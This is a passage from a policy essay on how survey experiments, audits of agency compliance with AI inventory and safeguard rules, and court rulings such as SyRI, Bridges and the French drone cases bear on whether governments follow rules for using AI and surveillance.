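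Telling people that torture is illegal may also sway them simply by reminding them that it is cruel. Adam Chilton tested this possibility with a survey on solitary confinement in American prisons, a domestic subject he chose so that nobody would worry about foreign retaliation. Everyone read that prisons often use solitary confinement and that its supporters think discipline requires it. One group also read that critics say it violates prisoners' human rights, and another that critics say it violates human rights treaties the United States has signed. The general appeal to human rights made no difference to support for reform, but people who read about the treaties were roughly 4 percent more likely to support it.

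Chilton's experiment is the closest of these to the case of a welfare office using AI, because it concerns how a public agency treats people in its power. The effect was small, but it came specifically from the treaties.

Sheppard and von Stein (2022), in *Attitudes and Action in International Refugee Policy*, described Australia's restrictive immigration policy to Australians and varied whether the objection to it was legal, moral or about Australia's reputation. Approval fell by 0.45 points on the survey's scale with the legal objection, 0.26 with the moral one and 0.16 with the one about reputation, though the last drop could not be distinguished from zero. The margins of error for the legal and moral objections overlap, so the study provides only modest evidence that legal objections persuade people more than moral ones do.

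Voters seldom hear only the legal objection to a policy, because the government is usually defending it too. In *Rulers or Rules*, Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim (2019) therefore varied both messages. People in the United States, Australia and India read about a policy restricting the entry of refugees. Some read that it probably broke international law, some that national leaders endorsed it, and some both. The legal message lowered support by at most 10 percentage points, and the endorsement did not significantly weaken that effect. The endorsement made American Republicans, whose party held the presidency, more likely to believe that the restriction was legal, but it did not change their support for it.

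### Drone strikes

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, got a different result in 2014 when she asked Americans about drone strikes. She explained on Good Authority that she thought ordinary polls built in the government's assumptions by describing the targets as terrorists and leaving out legal doubts. Her nine versions of the question varied whether the strikes were legally authorised and whether they followed the rules of war that protect civilians. About 52 percent supported the strikes when the question raised no such doubts. Doubts about authorisation made no significant difference, but support fell to between 27 and 29 percent when the question raised doubts about whether the targets were fighters or mentioned the effect on civilians.

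Kreps interprets this as concern for humanitarian law, which covers both points. But respondents may have objected to killing civilians whatever the law said. If so, a newspaper story about families who wrongly lost their housing support would turn more people against a welfare algorithm than a story about a missing impact assessment.

A critic on the legal website Just Security objected that the questions encouraged answers hostile to drones and that the sample was unbalanced. It was 59 percent Democrats and 25 percent Republicans, while the Pew Research Center then put the shares at 48 and 39 percent. The imbalance does not invalidate the comparison between versions of the question, because respondents were still assigned to them at random. It could exaggerate the drop if Democrats react more strongly to civilian deaths.

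Kreps and Wallace had reached a more favourable conclusion about law's influence in a September 2013 survey of about 2,000 American adults, described in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*. They showed respondents criticism of the strikes from international organisations and campaign groups. The criticism influenced people most when it called the strikes illegal, and less when it called them ineffective. The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Kreps's questions raised doubts about whether a law permitted the strikes, while the earlier survey used accusations from specific kinds of critic, and an accusation is easier to understand than a gap in legal authority.

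Reciprocity may matter too. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* reports a separate experiment that gives qualified support to the idea that democracies obey the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same. His result on solitary confinement shows that reciprocity is not always necessary, which is encouraging for AI rules that protect a government's own residents.

### When the law backfired

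In *Violence, Nonviolence, and the Effects of International Human Rights Law*, Lupu and Wallace (2019) asked people in India, Israel and Argentina about governments that repress opposition groups. Indians approved of their government less when they read that it had violated international law. In Israel the same information probably raised approval. Yet in the 2023 torture experiment, Israelis who read about the law became slightly less supportive of torture. The 2019 experiment asked about the government and the 2023 one about a practice, and a person can dislike torture and still rally behind a government that outsiders accuse.

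In all three countries, violence by the opposition made people more willing to accept repression. An obvious way for a government to defend scanning protesters' faces is therefore to talk about the violent protesters.

Cope and Crabtree (2020) interviewed 1,335 people face to face in Turkey in September 2017 for *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law*. They found that information about the country's duties to refugees backfired, most strongly among supporters of the governing party.

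Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, offer an explanation for such reversals. They surveyed 6,742 people in Turkey, India, Indonesia and South Africa about the accusation that Russia had committed war crimes in Ukraine. Some respondents read that the accusation came from the International Criminal Court, others that it came from the United States, and a control group read neither. When it came from the United States, people became less likely to believe that Russia was guilty and less willing to support sanctions. When it came from the Court, belief and support generally rose a little, though often too little to rule out chance. Chaudoin and Lim argue that people respond according to what they already believe and how much they trust the accuser. Making the accusation also raised the Court's credibility and lowered that of the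 United States.

Their respondents were judging another country, so the result may not apply directly to people judging their own government. It does suggest that people could react differently to the same breach of an AI rule depending on who reported it. Supporters of a nationalist government might believe a report from their own country's data protection authority but dismiss one from the European Commission.

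### Autonomous weapons and government AI

Researchers have run more survey experiments on autonomous weapons than on any other use of AI, but they have mostly varied the danger of the weapons and the threat from the enemy. In Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying information about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was highest in China. *AI on the Battlefield* surveyed 2,500 Americans about developing such weapons and about international cooperation to reduce their dangers, and revisited the claim that outside threats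 drive support for the weapons.

None of this shows whether people would object more to an autonomous weapon because it was illegal. An experiment could add a sentence about the law, but there is no treaty on these weapons, so the sentence would have to cite general rules such as the duty to spare civilians. Respondents might then react to the danger it implied rather than to the illegality, as they may have done in the drone survey.

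Police and welfare AI would be easier to test, because the rules are more specific. Researchers could tell all respondents that police scan the faces of everyone at a railway station, and tell half of them that EU law bans it. None of the experiments described here did this, so any guess about the result has to rely on experiments about prisons, refugees and torture. The effect might be larger for AI, because most people have thought less about government software than about torture, and people with weak opinions are easier to persuade. It might also be smaller, because skipping a required assessment sounds like a technicality.

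### From a survey answer to a government's decision

Everyone in a survey's treated group learns about the breach, but in ordinary life most people never hear of it. If a legal message lowers support by 10 points among those who hear it, the most that Strezhnev and colleagues found, and one voter in five hears it, national support falls by 2 points. A policy with a narrow majority might lose it, but most policies would survive. Respondents also usually answer within minutes of reading the message, when its effect is probably strongest. Repeated news coverage could sustain the effect, but respondents read the message only once.

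According to *Strategies of Contestation*, governments also defend themselves publicly by exploiting international rules, which are often ambiguous. Chaudoin and Lim summarise an experiment by Morse and Pratt in which replies from an accused government generally made people less willing to punish it, and rebuttals from an international organisation only partly reversed this effect. Vague AI rules, such as the AI Convention's duty to test systems "where appropriate", make such defences easier because few voters would know whether to believe a minister's excuse.

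People who change their opinion may still do nothing about it. Putnam and Shapiro told Americans about forced labour in Myanmar. Information about international law made them more supportive of government sanctions, but no more willing to say they would boycott goods from Myanmar themselves. It therefore seems optimistic to expect people to change their vote over another person's benefit claim.

Surveys may themselves do harm. According to *Breaking Bad*, asking Americans their preferences about war crimes left them with a poorer understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war. Publishing the results of earlier surveys could also increase support for war crimes, perhaps because people are influenced by what others seem to accept.

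Public opinion matters only if officials respond to it, and there is some evidence that they do. Chu and Recchia found in 2022 that seeing polling data changed senior politicians' views on international issues. Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. In an experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (2025), British parliamentarians and British and American government employees were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none when the public supported it. Public opinion can therefore push a government towards a breach as well as away from one. That is a problem for AI rules that protect unpopular people, such as asylum seekers or welfare claimants suspected of fraud, because a government may gain votes by treating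 them harshly.

Treaties may matter less to the average voter than to professional campaigners. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor asked experienced staff of campaign organisations how much harder their work would be without particular human rights documents. The staff expected it to be harder without the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not binding, and harder still without the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is. Their main reason was that losing the treaty would make it more difficult to take governments to court and hold them to account. Campaigners know their work well, but they may overestimate how much the tools they are trained to use matter.

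## Audits of government agencies that were told to follow AI rules

Audits count how many agencies did what a rule required, whereas survey experiments record what people say about a government that breaks one. University researchers, official auditors and trade journalists have audited compliance with AI rules since 2022, mostly in the United States, where agencies must publish much of their paperwork. These counts are less useful for judging whether the rules are effective, because most of the rules apply to nearly every agency at once, leaving few others for comparison.

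### The first American inventories

In December 2020, a few weeks before he left office, President Trump signed an executive order on trustworthy AI in government. It required federal agencies to publish an inventory of the AI systems they use and update it every year. Military, intelligence and independent regulatory agencies were exempt. Later guidance made the first inventories due in March 2022. The order set no penalty for agencies that published nothing.

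Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked what had happened by November 2022. They broke down this order, a 2019 order on American leadership in AI and a 2020 law into 45 separate instructions, then looked for public evidence that anyone had followed each one. Where an instruction was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt. They could still verify fewer than 40 percent. For 58 percent they could not tell either way. (Their text and their summary table disagree about the share of the 45 instructions that the government had definitely carried out, with 27 percent in the text and 16 in the table.)

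They also looked for the inventories of 220 agencies, trying the prescribed web address, a general web search, the agency's own search box and a central government library. They found no inventory for 76 percent. Some of these agencies may have had no AI to list, so the researchers narrowed the group to 49 agencies that an earlier study had confirmed as AI users. Of these, 47 percent had published no inventory.

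The published inventories had odd gaps. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory, for example, left out the facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), one of its agencies, used on travellers entering and leaving the country. CBP had built a public website about the system and published six privacy assessments of it, so confusion seems a likelier explanation than an attempt to hide it.

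Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of expertise, staff and leadership, which unclear rules made worse. The 2019 order, for example, required some agencies to publish plans for regulating AI but did not list them. The researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee which agencies were covered and got no answer. Their explanation is close to the managerial account, but they acknowledge other possibilities, including that agencies took less notice of an order from a president who was about to leave.

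Several agencies posted an AI inventory, or a statement that they had no AI, after the researchers released their findings in December 2022. Nearly all of these agencies fall under a 1990 law that gives the White House budget office more authority over their finances. Bad publicity or the budget office may have prompted them to post, and the timing fits either explanation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the inventories were still poor a year later. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its auditors compared 20 inventories with the official instructions and found missing or inaccurate data in 15. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. The budget office, which was supposed to supervise the other agencies, had not issued the guidance that the 2020 law required.

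### Better filing without a penalty

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and to publish a compliance plan by that September. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 86 percent of large agencies published a plan, compared with 12 percent for the plans required by the 2019 order. The two figures cover different groups of agencies, and the later one drops to 64 percent when smaller agencies are included, but the improvement is still large.

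No new penalty explains the improvement. The 2024 memorandum made clearer who had to comply, provided a template and made one official at each agency responsible. These are the managerial account's remedies, and the improvement is the best evidence for that account in the American record. But the duty was easy to meet. Of the 42 plans, only 14 mentioned safeguards for generative AI (which writes text or makes images), and nine explained how the safeguards worked. Commerce described AI governance as "broadly unfunded", and 89 percent of the chief AI officers already had another senior job. According to FedScoop's *Stanford report*, the researchers warned, based on interviews, of "a culture of compliance theater".

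The second Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 and asked for new plans by 30 September. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans soon after the deadline. Nine of the two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor the AI strategy due at the same time. When reporters asked, NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the federal government shutdown, which had begun on 1 October. Some of the plans that were filed had barely changed from the previous year's. The Energy Department, for example, described its problems with data and computing in almost the same words.

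| Duty | Checked in | Checked by | Agencies that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for regulating AI (2019 order) | November 2022 | Lawrence and colleagues | 5 of 41 |
| Publish an AI inventory (2020 order) | November 2022 | Lawrence and colleagues | 26 of 49 known to use AI |
| All AI requirements specific to the agency | 2023 | GAO | 10 of 23 |
| Publish a compliance plan (2024 memorandum) | October 2024 | Wang and colleagues | 30 of 35 large agencies |
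| Publish a compliance plan (2025 memorandum) | Autumn 2025 | FedScoop | About 13 of 24 large agencies |

### What M-25-21 demands

Besides requiring a plan, OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gave each agency until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards around every high-impact use of AI. The agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and train the people who run it. It must also provide a fail-safe, a way for people to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. If a system does not meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it.

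An agency has three lawful ways to keep a system running without the full set of safeguards. It can call the system a pilot, if the pilot is small and short and the chief AI officer has certified it. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk or get in the way of critical operations, and must tell OMB within 30 days. Or the agency can decide that the system is not high-impact in the first place. The memorandum presumes that some uses, such as identifying people by their faces, are high-impact, so an official who decides otherwise has to put the reasons in writing, and OMB can ask to see them.

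Each agency judges its own systems, and the chief AI officer who enforces the rule is also responsible for promoting AI. OMB can ask for evidence in its reviews and through the yearly inventory. Members of the public have less recourse because the memorandum gives them no rights. If a federal housing office skipped its impact assessment, a rejected applicant would need another law to sue under.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

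The inventories for 2025 showed that most agencies were far from ready to follow the rules. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses and found that more than 85 percent of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

After the deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported what 28 agencies had done. Some of the agencies' answers are more reassuring than their own lists.

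| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use; paused or ended any system that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard information for 90 deployed high-impact uses; withdrew or retired four others |
| NASA | Reported safeguards on its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed monitoring unfinished and no independent review |
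| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update and did not reply |

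Veterans Affairs completed the forms even though it had far more to do than Labor or NASA and faced no obvious punishment for doing it badly. If agencies followed rules only when they were enforced, we would not expect this. But its systems include tools that help doctors read breast exams and colonoscopies, which hospitals have their own reasons to test, so the rule may have required little more than a record of work already under way.

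The agencies that missed the deadline include those with some of the most coercive powers. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph someone and match the face against a database, before it had finished the impact assessment. ICE could do this until April, when it had to have the safeguards in place or stop using the app.

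The Department of Homeland Security posted an updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had by then filled in most of the safeguard sections for its more than 50 high-impact uses. For the three months before the update, nobody outside the department could tell whether those systems were running without the safeguards.

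Lack of capacity is a weaker excuse here than it was in 2022. A partial shutdown of more than 50 days must have slowed the Department of Homeland Security down, but it is a large department, and agencies had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, pointed out that they had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

### Changing the label instead of the system

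An agency can also meet a deadline by reclassifying a system so that the deadline no longer applies to it. Suppose an agency has ten high-impact systems and four of them have all the safeguards, a compliance rate of 40 percent. If it then decides that five of the other six are not high-impact, its compliance rate rises to 80 percent, or four out of five, without any system becoming safer.

Some relabelling is sensible. The two Energy Department systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Copilot is a general office assistant and seems unlikely to have been the principal basis for decisions about people's rights, so the original label may have been wrong.

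Two changes at Homeland Security are harder to defend. CBP downgraded a system that lets travellers identify themselves by phone, without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard answers it had already published. ICE moved a licence plate reading tool back to "pilot", the status that exempts a system from most safeguards, although the tool went into operation in September 2025, according to the department's inventory. The tool's safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress", disappeared. Neither change proves that an official was trying to escape the rule. But this is what one would expect under the enforcement account, since the agency kept a tool it valued and dropped the duty attached to it.

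Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 that agencies had labelled risky in 2024, 175 (about 85 percent) kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of those 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including some that sort threats reported to FBI field offices. Eight other uses gained a risk label.

The rule had also changed in between. Under the Biden administration, a system counted if it controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, whereas under M-25-21 it must be "a principal basis" for the decision. Because the new test is narrower, an agency could drop a label in good faith, and agencies cited the new test for more than half of the 32 downgrades. They placed another 110 uses in a new group, presumed high-impact but judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025,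 per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told reporters that it can be very hard to say whether software is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to say whether it played a part.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised that software used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the software's assessment, that review justifies the decision. The argument depends on the official actually doing that review, and a manager with 400 applications and a ranked list may well start at the top and stop when the interview slots are full.

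However, OPM's chief information officer justified the advice by writing that agencies had been "overly cautious" and were treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Agencies that obeyed only under threat of enforcement would not have volunteered for extra safeguards. These agencies seem to have been following the rule, and then another part of the government told them that they didn't need to.

### One small agency and its auditors

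The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agency is unable or unwilling to comply. It had used machine learning to catch fraud in pandemic loan programmes since at least 2021, and in 2022 Congress required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline.

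FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports the explanations that Small Business Administration (SBA) officials gave when GAO looked into this. An internal list from 2024 had 21 uses, but by March 2025 the agency had retired or paused all of them or had never deployed them. It wanted time to check them against new presidential orders, and its chief information officer had changed several times in a few months. These explanations fit the managerial account well. The agency agreed with GAO's recommendation to write proper procedures.

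In September, the agency's own inspector general published a review. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA was piloting a system to detect fraud in pandemic loans and had left it out of the inventory. Agencies have to list pilots too. The inspector general thought the system was high-impact because it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent, but managers replied that it was not high-impact.

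Staff turnover can't explain this the way it can explain a late list, because the managers had considered the label and rejected it. They may have honestly read the test as narrowly as OPM does. But a fraud flag can seriously harm a small firm, and the agency had a reason to prefer the narrow reading because it was expanding its anti-fraud work with the data company Palantir at the time.

The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which will stay open until it provides evidence that it has acted on them. Neither the inspector general nor GAO can fine the agency, but both can audit it again. A House committee had already approved a bill that would require the SBA to report on its AI every year. An agency that files nothing can expect more scrutiny, which is a mild burden but perhaps not a trivial one for its managers.

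### Canada, the Netherlands and Britain

Outside the United States the rules are often lighter, and researchers have checked them less often.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to fill in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns a system one of four impact levels, and to publish the result. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, can respond to a breach with any measure allowed by the country's financial administration law. In April 2024, a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of 303 automated tools it had found in the federal government. Departments had published only about twenty assessments by then.

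That doesn't mean departments broke the rule more than 90 percent of the time, because Redden's register includes tools of all kinds, while the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions about people and leaves out many older ones. Nobody outside the government could work out the true rate, because there was no official list of systems to compare with the assessments. The government published its first register, with more than 400 systems, in late 2025.

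The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. No law required agencies to use the register. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, an independent body that reports to parliament, asked government organisations what AI they had. Seventy of them reported 433 systems, only 5 percent of which were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

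In 2022, the same court had checked nine algorithms used by government bodies against a list of basic requirements, such as those on bias, security and control over how the algorithm performs. Three passed and six failed. The sample was tiny and not chosen at random, so the failure rate can't be applied to the whole government. But the auditors examined working systems, while most of the American counts rely on what agencies chose to write about theirs.

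Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that affects the public. It began as a voluntary pilot in 2021, and the government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, with no penalty for failing to comply. That November, the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the change. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. In a National Audit Office survey published in 2024, 32 of 87 public bodies said they were already using AI, usually for one or two purposes each. The number of records rose after the press and parliament took an interest, but the government was also pressing departments to publish by then, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two.

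### Naming the authorities for the AI Act

Most EU member states also appear to have been late in naming their authorities under the AI Act. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of contact points covered only eight of the 27.

Neither account explains this result well. The duty was clear and required few resources, so the managerial account can explain the delay only by the time some countries needed to pass a new law first. The enforcement account has trouble because the states faced a possible lawsuit and fine, which is more than any American agency has to fear from OMB. Governments may have reasonably expected that the Commission would not go to court over a few months' delay, and a penalty that would come years later, if at all, gave them little reason to hurry.

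### What an inventory leaves out

Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI uses in the 2025 inventories of 41 American agencies, 69 percent more than in 2024 and about five times the number in 2023. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 agencies and puts the rise from 2024 at 105 percent, apparently because it started from a lower count for that year.

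Neither figure measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research projects and had not greatly changed what it did. Brookings also cautions that offices fill in the lists themselves and are sometimes unsure what to report.

Lawful exemptions also keep many AI uses off public lists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Internal Revenue Service had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. The public list left out 65 of them, more than half, because they were too sensitive or counted as research.

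*AI Use by the US Government* (Schneier on Security, 2026) criticizes the 2025 inventory for giving too little detail on how agencies use each system, so readers could easily jump to alarming conclusions about tools that are neither new nor dangerous. Readers could just as easily be falsely reassured. For example, two housing offices could both report that they had tested their software before using it. Their entries could look the same even if one office had found and fixed a flaw that wrongly rejected disabled applicants, while the other had run the software on ten old cases and filed the result.

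To learn whether the rule had made people safer, an auditor would need to know how often each system was wrong, how many people appealed and won, and whether officials ever changed or switched off a system because of what an assessment found. The inventories don't require most of this information, though they sometimes record that a system has been retired. In July 2026 Homeland Security listed an ICE tool called Hurricane Score as retired. Since 2019 the tool had rated how likely people were to flee while their immigration cases were pending. It was a high-impact system, and the agency gave it up within months of the deadline. The safeguards may have been more trouble than the tool was worth, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't worked very well.

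## Court and regulator rulings against government AI, and what governments did next

Most of the audits counted what agencies had written about themselves. Courts have stronger powers, since they can order a government to hand over its files and ban it from using a system. Between 2020 and 2023, courts in the Netherlands, Britain, France and Argentina, as well as the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, ruled against governments that had used software or cameras to watch people. Enough time has passed to see how each government responded.

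Suppose a judge rules that a welfare office's software is unlawful because nobody assessed whom it might harm. The office could stop using the software, or it could write the missing assessment and carry on, which is procedural repair. The ministry could also ask parliament to pass a law permitting the software, which is legalising the practice afterwards. All three would bring the government into compliance, but only the first guarantees that applicants are no longer subject to the software.

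No court or regulator fined a government in any of the five cases. An order to stop takes away a tool the government wanted, but the government had no right to use it, so the order only makes the government do what the law already required.

### SyRI: the system ended, but data sharing continued

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch tool for finding fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies that wanted to examine a neighbourhood pooled their records on matters such as work, housing, debts and benefits. Software compared the combined records with a risk model and flagged people who seemed likely to be breaking the rules, whom the agencies could then investigate. Nobody was required to tell people that they had been flagged.

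Five organisations and two individuals sued the state. The organisations included a lawyers' human rights committee, the campaign group Privacy First and the National Clients' Council, which represents people on benefits. The claimants relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A treaty gave them their strongest argument because, under the Dutch constitution, judges cannot strike down an act of parliament as unconstitutional but can set one aside when it conflicts with a binding treaty. Simmons expected treaties to provide this kind of legal leverage.

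On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled for the claimants (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to process personal data. But the state had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the judges couldn't check how it worked. The state had also used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problematic, and the judges saw a risk that the system would link poverty or a migrant background with fraud.

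The court declared that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding force, which left the ministry without a legal basis for running it. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) loosely summarizes this as an order to stop using SyRI. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the court about the system's effects on the poorest people and called the judgment a "clear victory".

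In April 2020 the Dutch government announced that it would not appeal and would stop using SyRI. It gave up very little, since *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that the system had not uncovered a single case of fraud. Even a government that follows only the rules that can be enforced against it should be willing to abandon a tool that does not work, so this case is weak evidence that a court can make a government abandon a tool that works.

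The judgment also left the state free to combine data under other laws. In December 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the authorities had kept using a slimmed-down version of the system in poor neighbourhoods, on a different legal basis. If so, the government continued part of the practice after officially ending SyRI.

In the same month that it gave up on SyRI, the government sent parliament a broader bill on data processing by partnerships of public bodies, known by its Dutch initials, WGS. The bill allowed several kinds of partnership, including regional centres against organised crime and a network that traces unexplained wealth, to pool and analyse personal data. Opponents nicknamed it "Super SyRI", and the Dutch data protection authority urged the senate to reject it. The senate passed it in June 2024, and it took effect in March 2025.

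The nickname is somewhat unfair, because the partnerships mostly deal with serious crime, and the law requires them to explain to the public the patterns and indicators their automated analysis uses. The SyRI legislation had no such requirement, and its secrecy was the main reason it was struck down. The Dutch government stopped one system and legalised a wider practice with better safeguards.

### Bridges: better paperwork and far more scanning

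South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. A camera films people as they walk past, and software measures each face and compares it with a watchlist. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident who was not on any watchlist, believed the cameras had scanned him twice, while he was Christmas shopping and at a protest outside an arms fair. He sued the force with support from the campaign group Liberty and lost in 2019.

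Bridges won his appeal in August 2020, when the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (Deka Chambers, *Judgment in Bridges*, 2020). Tomlinson's *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable* (2020) calls it the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology.

His main success was on Article 8, the treaty provision that SyRI had also violated. A state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which requires rules clear enough to limit what officials can do. The force's policies left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to point the cameras. One watchlist category covered people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anyone. The force had also failed to carry out a proper data protection impact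 assessment. It had breached its duty to consider equality as well, because it had never checked whether the software was less accurate for women or for people from ethnic minorities.

The judges rejected Bridges's argument that scanning him was a disproportionate interference with his privacy, because the effect on any one passer-by was very small. A ruling for him on this point would have been the hardest for the police to get around. The force could correct each fault the judges did find by writing better documents and testing its software.

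The court formally declared that the police had acted unlawfully, but it did not ban the technology. South Wales Police did not appeal, paused its live deployments and began rewriting its policies. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for forces in England and Wales, published national guidance on choosing watchlists and locations. In tests published in 2023, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups or between men and women at the settings police were using. At a more permissive setting, the software produced more false alarms for Black people.

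This procedural repair looks sincere, and it fits Koh's account of how disputes turn a rule into official routine. Officers planning a deployment today have to follow steps that exist largely because of one case, though they may never have read about it.

Police, however, now scan far more faces. South Wales Police scanned an estimated 500,000 over about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018. In 2024, British forces together scanned nearly 4.7 million, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to the Guardian and Liberty Investigates. The 2017–18 and 2024 figures are not strictly comparable because the first covers a single force.

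The ruling probably delayed some police use of facial recognition in 2020 and 2021, though the pandemic would have emptied the streets anyway. It may also have helped the technology spread by making chief constables more confident about using the cameras, since forces could now tell the public that they were following rules a court had asked for. The two effects are hard to separate because no comparable country had the same police and software but no judgment.

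In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with a wanted man near London Bridge station, and officers stopped and questioned him. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, went to court, arguing that the force's policy still gave officers too much choice over where to use the cameras. Bridges had made essentially the same complaint, and this policy was written after he won. The High Court heard the case in January 2026.

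No act of parliament specifically governs police use of facial recognition, so forces rely on general police powers, data protection law and guidance. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. While the consultation was still open, the Home Office announced an increase in facial recognition vans from ten to fifty. A statute could impose tighter limits than the guidance does, but it would also put police use of the technology on firmer legal ground, much as French legislation did for police drones.

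### French drones: three defeats and then a law

The French case shows how a ministry behaved when judges and a regulator repeatedly told it to stop using a surveillance tool it valued. It is not strictly an AI case, because the tool was drones with cameras but no facial recognition.

In the spring of 2020, Paris police used drones to check whether people were obeying the lockdown. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In May the court ordered the state to stop until it had either adopted a proper legal text or fitted the drones with a device that made it impossible to identify anyone.

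The police chose the technical route, adding software that blurred people in the footage, and went on flying drones over demonstrations. La Quadrature du Net sued again, and on 22 December the Conseil d'État (2020) ruled that blurring did not solve the problem, because the drone still captured clear images and sent them to a police server before the software altered them. It ordered the Paris police to stop using drones to watch gatherings in public places.

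The December order applied only to Paris. In January 2021 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, extended the ban to all Interior Ministry services nationwide (Desai, Anadolu news agency). The regulator found that no legal text authorised the ministry's drone flights. The ministry had also failed to send the regulator its own impact assessment, which had found that the drones posed a high risk to people's rights (MediaLaws, *CNIL sanctions Ministry of Interior for unlawful use of drones*).

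CNIL's *Délibération n° SAN-2021-003* (2021) records that the official who investigated the ministry's camera drones proposed a reprimand and an order to comply. The regulator publicly reprimanded the ministry and ordered it to stop the flights until a legal framework existed. The official could not have proposed a fine, because French law does not let the regulator fine the state. A company that had flown hundreds of unlawful camera drones could have been fined millions of euros.

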